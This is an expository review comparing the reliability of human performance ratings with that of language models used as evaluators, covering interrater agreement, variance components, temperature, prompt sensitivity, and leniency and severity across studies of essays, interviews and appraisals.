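Raters who watch together do seem to agree more. In *.80 and Beyond*, Burke, Landis and Burke (2014) estimate their interrater reliability at about 0.80, compared with the classic estimate of 0.52 for ordinary supervisors. The variation in ratings that raters don't share therefore falls from 48% to 20%. If nothing else differed, separate observation would explain 28 of the 48 points, or more than half of the disagreement between ordinary supervisors.

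The 28 points are probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, because other things differ too. The provisional 0.80 comes from fields such as healthcare, and it is easier to agree on whether a nurse followed a procedure than on whether a manager had a good year. An unusual shift will also mislead both people who watch it, and their shared mistake will raise the correlation.

Watching the same performance does not remove disagreement between raters either. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) points out that judges in professional sports such as boxing frequently disagree, even though they see the same contest and have a much simpler task than a manager.

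Rothstein examined ratings of 9,975 people in 79 organisations and found that supervisors agreed more the longer they had known the employee. Interrater reliability correlated with the logarithm of months known at 0.73 for one type of rating and 0.65 for another, and the relationship was strongest in the first twelve months.

This fits neither side's account neatly. A supervisor's fixed leniency wouldn't fade with exposure, and neither would a real difference between client work and logistics. The luck of a small sample would. A supervisor who has seen an employee for six weeks may have caught a bad patch, so that the rating is accurate about those weeks but wrong about the employee. More observation brings the rating closer to one that a colleague would recognise.

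### Counting part of the rater's share as knowledge

Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the difference between raters reflects real differences in performance. Supervisors' appraisals don't record which parts of the job each supervisor saw, so the researchers used a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors score candidates on several exercises designed to resemble different parts of a job. Two earlier studies had separated the assessors' personal quirks from real changes in how candidates performed from one exercise to another. The real changes accounted for 34% of the variation in one study and 38% in the other.

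They then counted 34% or 38% of the systematic rater-related variation in supervisors' ratings as reliable rather than as error, and left the residual as error. Overall scores at the British manufacturer average the ratings of about two supervisors. The ratee's general performance accounted for 49.7% of the variation in those scores, and rater-related effects for 49.9%. Adding 38% of the second figure to the first gives a reliability of 0.69.

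| Reliability of overall scores | All rater variance is error | Part of it counts as real (highest estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Banks, retailers and other firms | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The recalculated figures are still below the usual textbook standard, but using them would change the published accuracy of selection tests. With a reliability of 0.69 instead of 0.52, the corrected correlation for structured interviews drops from 0.49 to 0.42.

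The result depends almost entirely on the borrowed percentage. At the manufacturer, every tenth of the rater's share that is counted as knowledge adds about 0.05 to the reliability, so 10% would give 0.55 and 50% would give 0.75. Jackson and colleagues call theirs a theoretical estimate, and they note that assessment-centre exercises differ on purpose. The 34% and 38% were also shares of all the variation in assessment-centre ratings, and the same percentage may not apply to the rater's share of an appraisal.

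The recalculation also counts part of each supervisor's leniency as knowledge. A supervisor who saw Dana only with clients may know something special about Dana, but a habit of scoring everyone 2 points high doesn't reflect knowledge of any particular person. Leniency makes up roughly two-fifths of the systematic rater effects at the manufacturer. If all of it is counted as error and 38% of the rest as knowledge, the reliability is about 0.61.

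Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment that could directly test whether differences between raters are error. Every rater would assess the same people in several work settings. If all the raters scored an employee higher with clients than in logistics, the difference would reflect how she performed in each setting. If one rater scored her lower than the others did in every setting, that gap would come from the rater. Some raters would also receive training in common standards, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of good work.

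*On putting the horse raters and criteria before the cart*, a commentary on research that splits ratings into components, recommends that organisations take the more modest step of agreeing on performance standards and training raters in them before collecting ratings. Low agreement would then be easier to interpret, because researchers could rule out the simplest explanation, that the raters had not been taught the same standards.

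### The argument over corrections

LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) renewed the dispute in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*. They observed that selection tests in older research explained at most about 16% of the variation in job performance, whereas many recent studies reported between 16% and 36% for a single test. They attributed much of the gain to the correction rather than to better tests. The arithmetic supports this, since dividing 16% by a reliability of 0.52 gives 31% with no change to the test.

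Their main demonstration applied the same corrections to several tests and then combined them, and the result looked too good to believe. For example, if a battery of tests explained 45% of the variation in a supervisor's ratings, the correction would raise that to 87% of the variation in performance. Few psychologists think anyone can predict a person's work that well before hiring them.

Shen and colleagues (2014) replied in the same journal with *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52*. Some correction is reasonable, since supervisors' random mistakes make a test look worse than it is. Defenders of 0.52 could also point to several meta-analyses that had arrived at it, but that agreement shows only that the correlation is stable. If supervisors like Dana's two are both right, they will go on disagreeing in every new sample.

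LeBreton and colleagues, like Shen's side, described about half of the variation in ratings as measurement error. Shen's side would correct for the error, but LeBreton and colleagues concluded that ratings are "fundamentally flawed" and would stop accepting such poor measures. Murphy and DeShon question whether that half is error at all, so their objection applies to both sides.

### Raters with reasons to distort

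Murphy (2008), in *Explaining the Weak Relationship Between Job Performance and Ratings of Job Performance*, argues that many supervisors are not trying to give an honest score. He describes three kinds of model to explain why ratings track performance so poorly. In one-factor models, the cause is measurement error, and the remedy is a statistical correction. In multifactor models, the cause is systematic influences other than performance, which organisations should find and reduce. Mediated models add the rater's intentions, since a supervisor may know quite well how someone has performed and write down something else.

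Adler and colleagues, including Murphy, list four kinds of goal that can lead a supervisor to do this: to motivate the employee, to stay on good terms with them, to make the team look strong to senior managers, or to live up to a self-image, such as that of the boss who never gives top marks. Most of these goals push scores up. Few organisations reward accurate ratings or penalise inflated ones. In a 2013 survey, 89% of companies linked pay to ratings, so a supervisor who scores honestly may cost the team money.

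The opponents of ratings in that debate cite decades of attempts to improve them as evidence. Clearer scales and rater training produced little improvement in organisations, as we would expect if supervisors already knew how to rate accurately but had reasons not to. We would expect the same result if supervisors were seeing different work, because neither scales nor training change which work a supervisor sees. The failures are therefore clearer evidence against a lack of skill than for bad motives.

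Deliberate distortion makes it harder to tell information from error. A supervisor who thinks Dana deserves a 6 but gives her an 8 to stop her from leaving adds systematic variation that doesn't reflect her performance. Murphy and DeShon include political motives among the reasons raters differ, so even if their whole argument is right, not all systematic variation is information about performance. A high correlation between raters doesn't rule out distortion either, because it is unaffected when every supervisor inflates ratings by the same amount.

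### Consequences for a comparison with AI

Suppose an AI evaluator reads all of Dana's correspondence with clients but nothing about logistics, and gives her an 8. That rating matches one supervisor's, differs from the other's by 4 points and differs from their average by 2. A study that scored the evaluator against the average would record a 2-point error, even though the evaluator correctly judged what it read. The same study could make a program that had learned to reproduce an inflated average look more accurate than it is.

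Agreement between programs needs similar care. Two AI evaluators that read the same file have the same gaps in what they know, so the nearest human comparison is Burke's 0.80 for people who watched the same work, and not the 0.52 or 0.65 for supervisors who may have seen different things. (Which human standard suits which purpose is a larger question, for a later section.)

How much this matters depends on what is being scored. An AI evaluator that reads an essay misses no private observations, because human markers have none, and the same is largely true of a recorded interview. But in an annual appraisal, Dana's logistics supervisor may know that she kept a warehouse running during a strike. If nobody wrote that down, a program working from the company's records will score her without it.

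## Consistency and idiosyncrasy in AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can be strict with everyone, can rate one particular person higher than other evaluators do, and can return a different score when it runs again. Human ratings show the same rater effects, and researchers can measure both with the same methods. Researchers first have to decide what counts as one rater, which is obvious for people but not for software.

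### What counts as one AI rater

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score applicants' written answers, and one applicant gets 6 out of 10. The score might have been different on a second run, with differently worded instructions, with a newer version of the model, or with another vendor's model. Running the model again resembles asking the same interviewer twice, and using another vendor's model resembles asking a different interviewer. Changes in wording or version have no obvious human equivalent.

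Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared three of these changes using two small OpenAI models that chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 29 questions. When a model repeated a comparison, its choice differed from its usual one about 14% of the time. Rewording the instructions changed the usual choice in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two models' usual choices differed on 24% of the questions. These rates are high partly because Yagubyan picked pairs of answers that were close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between repeats, so some of the 14% may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The rewording test covered only ten questions, but it suggests that changing the wording can matter as much as changing the model.

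Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that the best wording also depends on the model. They had three models mark psychology assignments from three British universities, and tried 27 prompts on about a fifth of the assignments. The prompts differed in how much of the marking rubric they contained, whether they included how common each grade was, and whether the model had to give a mark directly, criterion by criterion, or after choosing a degree class. Each model came closest to the human marks with a different prompt, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that prompt contained no rubric. No model or prompt was best at all three universities.

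Version changes are easy to overlook because the product often keeps its name. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) treated three versions of Claude Sonnet as separate raters, and every change of version in the study shifted the average score. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the three before the study was finished.

For most purposes, it makes sense to define one AI rater as one version of one model with one prompt and one set of settings, since that is the combination an employer would fix. Each call to that combination is then a repeat rating by the same rater. Some studies instead count each call as a separate rater, so the agreement they report between raters is really one rater's consistency across repeats.

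Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that when a study uses only one model and one prompt, the scores alone can't separate that combination's peculiarities from real differences between the answers. Repeating the same call many times doesn't help, because it shows only how much the scores vary by chance. Researchers need other models, other prompt wordings or a set of known correct scores.

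### Rating the same thing twice

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* reported how consistently raters repeat their own scores, as well as an interrater figure of 0.52. When supervisors rated the same employees on two occasions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 on average, across 12 samples and 1,374 employees. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other on every aspect of performance in the meta-analysis.

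Based on the two correlations, another supervisor would share 52% of the variation in a supervisor's ratings, 29% is stable but particular to the one supervisor, and 19% changes from one occasion to the next. These figures are approximate because the correlations come from different sets of studies. Also, when a supervisor rates an employee again, the supervisor may remember the first rating, which raises the correlation, and the employee's work may have changed, which lowers it.

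A second call to a language model uses identical text, and the model has no record of the earlier call unless the software supplies one. Any difference between the answers comes from the way the program produces them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws at random using the model's probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100% before drawing, which favours the most likely option. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely option.

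In this invented example, a model is scoring an answer out of 10:

| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 26% | 0% |
| 7 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance that two calls agree | 46% | 54% | 100% |

The model's probabilities are the same in all three columns. At temperature 0, the employer sees a 7 every time and cannot tell that the model gave other scores 40% of the probability.

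Temperature 0 does not quite guarantee identical answers, because small rounding differences on the provider's computers can change a model's choice between two almost equally likely options. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by having each score 122 short case summaries by medical students five times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly repeatable, reaching at least 0.99 on a coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o and Mistral Large reached at least 0.92, and Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached at least 0.88. On a stricter measure that counts only exact matches and corrects for chance, Mistral 7B reached between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on the prompt.

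All four models were therefore more repeatable than the average supervisor. But the five runs happened within an hour or two of one another, whereas supervisors in repeat studies have had time to change their minds. The models' advantage also comes partly from a setting. Nor does repeatability show that the scores are accurate, since a program that gave every summary the same score would be perfectly repeatable.

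### Twelve models, the same essays

To measure how much models differ from each other, researchers need several models to score the same work several times. Sunkavalli's study did this with 12 models and 2,377 essays in two languages.

Most of the analysis uses 977 Portuguese essays on eight questions. Students wrote them to practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and submitted them to public correction websites. The official rubric awards 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, so the maximum is 1,000. The other 1,400 essays are in English, cover four questions, and come from a 2012 competition for essay-scoring software. Two trained raters had scored each of these essays.

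Six of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, three were from Amazon, two from Meta and one from the Qwen family. Each model scored every essay at least three times in separate calls at temperature 0.7, except that Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable, scored only the Portuguese essays. The prompt contained a rubric and asked only for scores, and a length limit left the models no room to reason first. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Sunkavalli also had the models rescore twelve control essays at intervals to check whether any model had changed during the study.

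The study's main strength is that every model scored every essay. This let Sunkavalli separate a model's general severity from its views of particular essays, which Scullen and colleagues could not do for bosses. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

These are the components for the Portuguese essays' total scores:

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, compared with others on the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
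| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge (one model's general severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

(Sunkavalli calls the essay question the "prompt", but it is the topic the student wrote about and not the instruction to the model.)

The square root of a variance gives the typical size of an effect in points. Models typically differed from the average model by 64 points out of 1,000 in general severity. A model's severity on a particular essay typically differed from its general severity by about 59 points, and chance moved the score by 43.

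These components give the reliability of one score from one call to one model. The essay and its question together are the thing being measured, and they account for 60.2% of the variation. For ranking essays that one model has marked, severity drops out:

60.2 ÷ (60.2 + 1.0 + 14.3 + 7.8) = 0.72

For absolute scores, severity stays in:

60.2 ÷ 100 = 0.60

The 0.72 is also the correlation we would expect between two different models' scores. For two calls to the same model, the model's particular views are common to both scores, so they move to the top of the fraction:

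(60.2 + 1.0 + 14.3) ÷ (60.2 + 1.0 + 14.3 + 7.8) = 0.91

Ratings from the same model, like those from the same supervisor, therefore agree more with each other than with ratings from another. Averaging three calls to one model raises the reliability of its ranking from 0.72 to 0.77, but more calls cannot raise it above 0.80, because every call repeats the model's idiosyncrasies.

Lowering the temperature has a similar limit. When Sunkavalli rescored some of the essays at temperature 0, repetition variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the model, while average severity barely changed. But some of that variance becomes a fixed part of how the model rates a particular answer. In the invented example above, repeated calls at temperature 1 would average 6.8, while calls at temperature 0 always give 7, so every rating now includes the extra 0.2. The model becomes more consistent but doesn't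 necessarily agree any better with other models.

The table has two other weaknesses as a guide to AI evaluators in general. Half of the judges are Claude models, and related models may agree more than unrelated ones, so the judge-by-essay component may understate the differences an employer would find between vendors. The analysis also counts any preference shared by all 12 models as essay quality. The models' scores correlated with the human totals at 0.47 to 0.56, compared with 0.72 between models. Shared preferences could explain the gap, but so could errors in the human scores.

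### Why the shares are not comparable with those for supervisors

The three components that involve the judge add up to 32% of the variation, whereas the individual rater accounted for half or more in most of the studies of managers. This does not show that language models are less idiosyncratic than managers.

The 12 models all read the same text, but supervisors like Dana's may disagree because each saw a different part of the job. That disagreement would appear as a rater effect in a variance table.

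The shares also depend on who or what the raters are scoring. If the employees in a study are much alike, differences between them account for less of the variation, and the raters' share rises even if their judgment is no worse. Sunkavalli sampled the essays by their human scores and warns that this choice affects the shares. A total score across five competencies also contains less random error than a supervisor's score on a single quality.

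Human markers of the same essays make a fairer comparison. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven AI raters with two trained people on essays from an American school exam in Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, but the AI raters were reasonably consistent under some conditions, particularly on storytelling tasks. In Sunkavalli's English set, the correlation between the two trained raters' scores was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the essay question. The correlation of 0.72 between models falls within that range, although it comes from the Portuguese essays. Neither study suggests that models disagree much less than trained people do when both read the same text.

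### Nine models and ten interview answers

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports much worse results for job interviews. The audit tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March 2026. Each model acted as an interviewer at a large technology company and rated answers to questions such as "Tell me about a time you failed" on a five-point scale: No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire and Strong Hire. The models scored each answer between 10 and 50 times, at temperature 0 or the lowest setting available, for a total of 4,600 ratings.

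Repeat consistency ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement between the models was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. (The match with the classic 0.52 for supervisors is a coincidence, because the two statistics measure different things.)

The models also used little of the scale. They gave Leaning Hire 77.2% of the time, Leaning No Hire 14.0% and Hire 8.4%. They gave Strong Hire less than half a percent of the time and never gave No Hire. According to the audit, the ratings were only as varied as if they had been split evenly between two categories.

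#### What ten similar answers do to a coefficient

All of these results rest on ten answers, one for each question, from a single popular collection of interview advice on GitHub. People posted them as examples of good answers, so they probably varied much less in quality than real applicants' answers would. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it lowers a reliability coefficient whatever the rater does.

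Reliability is the variance between the answers divided by that variance plus the error variance. Suppose a rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and never changes:

| Spread of the answers' true quality (standard deviation) | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |

The same rater looks excellent with a mixed group of applicants and nearly useless with a very similar one.

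Zhu demonstrates the effect with a language model, using 210 short answers to science questions constructed so that the correct verdict on each point of a ten-point checklist was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and produced usable output for 180 of them, on which 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. Zhu then calculated a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how similarly the ten checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so even a judge that made no errors would have looked unreliable. In a simulation with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

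The interview audit's own figures show how misleading such coefficients can be:

| Model | Repeat consistency | Spread of scores across the ten answers | Largest spread across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

(Both spreads are standard deviations in points on the five-point scale.)

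GPT-5.4 mini's repeated scores for the same answer varied less than half as much as Gemini 3 Flash's, yet its coefficient is less than half as high. It gave nearly every answer the same rating, so even a little noise was large compared with the differences between answers. If its scores had been as spread out across answers as Gemini's, and its own noise had stayed the same, its coefficient would have been about 0.95.

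Both models scored the same ten answers, so a narrow range of quality among the answers cannot explain why the models differ. The audit has no human scores for the answers, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 mini's scores missed real differences between them or correctly showed few. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a clearer problem, because its scores for a single answer could vary more than its average scores varied between answers.

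Range restriction also affects the 0.52 agreement between models. If two models each give Leaning Hire nine times out of ten, they will match 82% of the time by chance, and a statistic that corrects for chance counts only agreement above that level. A more varied set of applicants, including some who were clearly unqualified, would probably have produced a higher figure.

#### Other claims in the audit

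The audit also reports the share of cases in which a model gave the same rating on every repeat, which was only 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. This measure is strict when there are many repeats. A model that gives its usual rating 95% of the time will give it on all of 10 repeats in 60% of cases, but on all of 50 repeats in only 8%.

According to the audit, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro correlated at 0.31, lower than the correlation between some models from rival companies. The rankings covered only ten answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, and the result is weak evidence for treating versions as separate raters. Rankings by two of Google's models correlated at 0.94, so models from the same company can agree closely.

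The audit's design does not support its claim that identical answers received ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question. Each question had its own answer, so the ratings may have differed because one answer was better than another.

### Small changes in wording

Repeat consistency also doesn't predict how a model will react to a slightly different prompt. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this by having seven models rate summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images at temperature 0. The researchers made small changes to the instructions, such as misspelling five words, adding three line breaks or replacing five words with synonyms.

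Choi and colleagues analysed the ratings with item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each piece of work is treated as a candidate and each wording of the prompt as a question. The method estimates a single underlying quality for each piece of work. For each wording, it estimates how much quality a given score requires and how sharply the scores separate good work from bad. The researchers then checked whether works that received the same score were equally similar in quality under every wording, accepting a variation of up to 10%. For summaries, GPT-4o's variation was 5% or 6% on relevance, consistency and fluency, but 29% on coherence. No model met the researchers' standards on every aspect rated.

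Those standards also required a reliability of at least 0.7, and Choi and colleagues took a lower figure as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this reliability, too, depends on how varied the work is. The objection does not apply to the result about wording, which is more useful to employers. An employer who fixes one prompt at temperature 0 may get the same score every time and never discover that a synonym would have changed it. Choi and colleagues regard a more thorough rewrite of the prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks.

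### Which human effects have an AI counterpart

Like human raters, AI evaluators differ in leniency and severity, with some models giving everyone lower scores than other models do. They also show a rater-by-ratee effect, which is the 14.3% for judge by essay in Sunkavalli's data.

This effect has fewer possible causes in a model than in a supervisor. A model that reads only Dana's file has no history with her and no private knowledge, so the effect can come only from how it weighs different features of the text. That weighting can still be unfair to particular people. Corsi and colleagues cite evidence that machine scores can vary with a writer's gender, race or first language when a model can infer these from the text.

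Chance affects an AI model's ratings as well as a supervisor's. A supervisor's ratings may shift with mood or tiredness, while a model's vary mainly because the software picks at random among possible scores. The employer can largely switch off this random selection.

Part of the human effect has no direct counterpart in AI evaluators, because it comes from supervisors seeing different work, having relationships with the people they rate and having reasons to inflate scores. Two models reading the same file have none of these reasons to disagree. An employer can bring some of them back, for instance by telling the model to be generous, or by supplying full records for some employees and thin ones for others. But uneven records would not show up as disagreement between models, because every model would read the same file for each employee.

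## Leniency, severity and crowding at the middle of the scale

A lenient rater's scores are higher on average than a reference for the same people, and a severe rater's are lower. The reference may be other raters' scores, an expert's judgment or a record of actual output. A rater who shows central tendency spreads scores less widely than the reference does, so weak performers score too high and strong ones too low.

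In this invented example, three raters score the same employees from 1 to 10:

| | Weak employee | Average employee | Strong employee | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 5 | 8 | – |
| Lenient rater | 4 | 7 | 10 | +2 |
| Central rater | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Rater with both faults | 5 | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The lenient rater and the central rater both give the weak employee a 4. If a company's supervisors rarely use the bottom of the scale, the reason could be either leniency or crowding at the middle. We need the scores of stronger employees to tell which.

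Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that researchers disagreed about how to define several rating faults and even more about how to calculate them, so two studies may use the same term for different quantities.

### Why a high average does not prove leniency

A supervisor who gives everyone 4 out of 5 may have a good team. Companies try to hire capable people and often dismiss those who do badly, so we would expect more good employees than bad ones. The labels on the scale don't show whether the ratings are too lenient either, because "exceeds expectations" depends on what the company expected.

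A narrow spread is just as ambiguous, as with the ten similar answers in the interview audit.

To show that a rater is lenient or favors the middle of the scale, a researcher needs to know what the scores should have been. In the experiment reported in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, fourteen experts scored performances in two jobs and agreed closely enough (0.97) that their average could serve as the true score. Researchers compared this average with the ratings of 146 students who watched the same performances on tape. Without such a standard, the usual measures of rater error are almost useless for judging accuracy, since they correlated with actual accuracy at only 0.05 on average in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989).

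Few companies have true scores to compare their staff ratings with, but the ratings tend to be distributed in a recognisable way. Rilke and Sliwka compiled published distributions from five-point scales, including a survey of 63 of America's hundred largest companies and the ratings of more than 6,000 managers at one multinational. Supervisors rarely used the bottom two levels. The largest group of employees was at the middle level in some firms and one level above it in others, and far more employees were above the middle than below it.

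### Three tests of one model

Rilke and Sliwka tested whether a language model's ratings are distributed in the same way. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in three studies, each with better evidence of the right rating than the one before.

#### Chief executives

In the first study, the model rated the 2024 performance of every S&P 500 chief executive. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% received the middle rating and almost none the lowest.

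This looks like a company's ratings, but for the reasons above it doesn't yet prove leniency. Rilke and Sliwka therefore told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. We can check the result without knowing who the worst executives are, because each rating should go to a fifth of the whole group. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of the executives and a 2 to 3.4%.

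Rating them in random groups of three or five spread the scores out, but mostly upwards. Even in groups of five, only 0.8% received a 1.

The prompt named the executive, the company and the year but gave no facts about performance, so the model could use only what it had learned in training. A rater who knows little about someone can reasonably choose the middle. But ignorance doesn't justify an average well above the middle, so the leniency is stronger evidence of a fault than the crowding at the middle.

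#### Job applications

In the second study, Rilke and Sliwka had the model write short applications for three junior jobs, each at one of five quality levels chosen at random. A separate copy of the model, which did not know the level, then rated them. When it rated applications one at a time with the ordinary labels, it mostly gave those from the lowest level a 2 or a 3.

Group rating worked much better here. When the model rated five applications together and had to sort them into fifths, about 20% landed in each. The averages in the two studies moved in opposite directions:

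| Average rating out of 5 | One at a time | In threes | In fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, ordinary labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Chief executives, fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications, ordinary labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications, fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

(A correct division into fifths would average 3. The figures for applications come from Rilke and Sliwka's regressions and assume an average set quality of 3.)

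Rating applications in fives also made the ratings more accurate. With ordinary labels, it reduced the typical gap between the rating and the set quality from 0.75 to 0.51 points. Asking for fifths instead of ordinary labels made the distribution look right but had almost no effect on accuracy. An employer could therefore get a perfectly even spread of ratings and still have many people rated too high or too low.

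The set quality is also an imperfect standard because it records what the model was told to write. One application from the "bottom 20%" is polite, coherent and honest about the applicant's limited experience. Many recruiters have seen worse, so a 2 might be a fair rating.

#### Workers with a known output

The third study has a correct answer to compare each rating with. It reuses an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024), in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average (42.5 correct out of 100) and the spread for all workers. They then rated the worker from 0 to 100, and the rating was supposed to match the worker's total number of correct answers.

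One page is a small sample, so the best rating lies between the page result and the overall average. A worker with 3 out of 10 on the page probably had some bad luck and will score above 30 overall. GPT-5-mini gave such workers about 36, and its ratings followed the statistically best line almost exactly.

Some supervisors, chosen at random, were told that their rating would set the worker's bonus, at two cents a point. They gave 9.7 points more for the same page result than the other supervisors did. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the bonus. The model was given the same sentence about the bonus, and its ratings did not change.

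| | Human supervisors | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for an average page, no bonus | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| Rating for an average page, with bonus | 52.4 | 42.5 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the page result and the bonus explain | 27% | 99% |

(The first two rows are calculations from the published regressions.)

The model's ratings were closer to workers' true output than the supervisors' ratings were, by 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 with one. Leniency explains only a small part of this advantage. Without a bonus, the supervisors were about right on average, but the model was still more accurate because individual supervisors gave very different ratings for the same page result. The bonus added less than 4 points to the gap.

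This is a strong result, but for a narrow task. The model only had to compare one number with a known average, and a spreadsheet formula would have done as well. Most appraisals have no measure that clear. When Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same information but asked for ordinary rating labels, 56.5% of its ratings were in the middle category, because it had no information about how many correct images would exceed expectations. Asking it which fifth each worker belonged in removed both the leniency and the crowding, even when it rated one worker at a time.

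### Models that mark harshly

GPT-5-mini's leniency with chief executives and applicants doesn't show that language models are lenient in general. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the human reference on the Portuguese essays. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the reference on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it.

The correction websites' scores come with no record of who gave them, so this reference may be too high or too low. The 219 points are the difference between two models' scores for the same essays, so they don't depend on the reference.

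Llama 3.3's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.50 and Sonnet 4.6's at 0.53, so a buyer who compared only correlations would have thought the two models nearly interchangeable. Differences in severity become visible when a pass mark is applied. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human score but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, whose average was 148 points below the reference.

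On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the most lenient and the harshest model differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of raters tends to exaggerate the models' spread, because a larger group usually contains more extreme members. Sunkavalli therefore compared standard deviations, and the models' were still 8 to 15 times as large as those implied by the trained pair.

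We can infer little about managers from that ratio. Examination boards train their raters to apply one standard, whereas leniency accounted for 22% to 25% of the variation in supervisors' ratings in two of the studies described earlier. The models had a scoring guide but no practice essays or feedback.

#### New versions

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of the same products on the Portuguese essays:

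| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

There is no trend towards leniency or severity, even within the Sonnet line. A school that replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 between one year and the next would see its average fall by 133 points with no change in the writing. Sunkavalli accessed every model through one Amazon service, so changes in how Amazon runs the models may explain part of the shifts.

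A model's severity also depends on how it is asked to score. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by as much as 0.8 of a standard deviation of the human scores, and not always in the same direction. Rewording the Portuguese scoring guide barely changed how the models ranked by severity, but rewording the English one changed the ranking considerably. An employer who has measured a model's severity with one form can't assume it will be the same with another.

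### Separating strictness from ability

Comparing averages reveals severity only when every rater scores the same work, which examiners rarely do. Exam boards therefore often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates ability and strictness together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that score summaries on a five-point scale:

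log [P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives the score c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next score up. Quality is a property of the summary, severity of the rater, and difficulty of the aspect being judged, since high scores may be harder to get on one aspect than on another. The threshold is how hard it is for anyone to move from c to c + 1. All four are measured in logits, which are logarithms of odds.

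Suppose an essay's quality is 1 logit, the difficulty is 0 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. If a rater of average severity (0) gives one of those two scores, the log odds of a 4 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.25, the log odds are −0.75 and the chance is 32%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.81, the chance is 79%.

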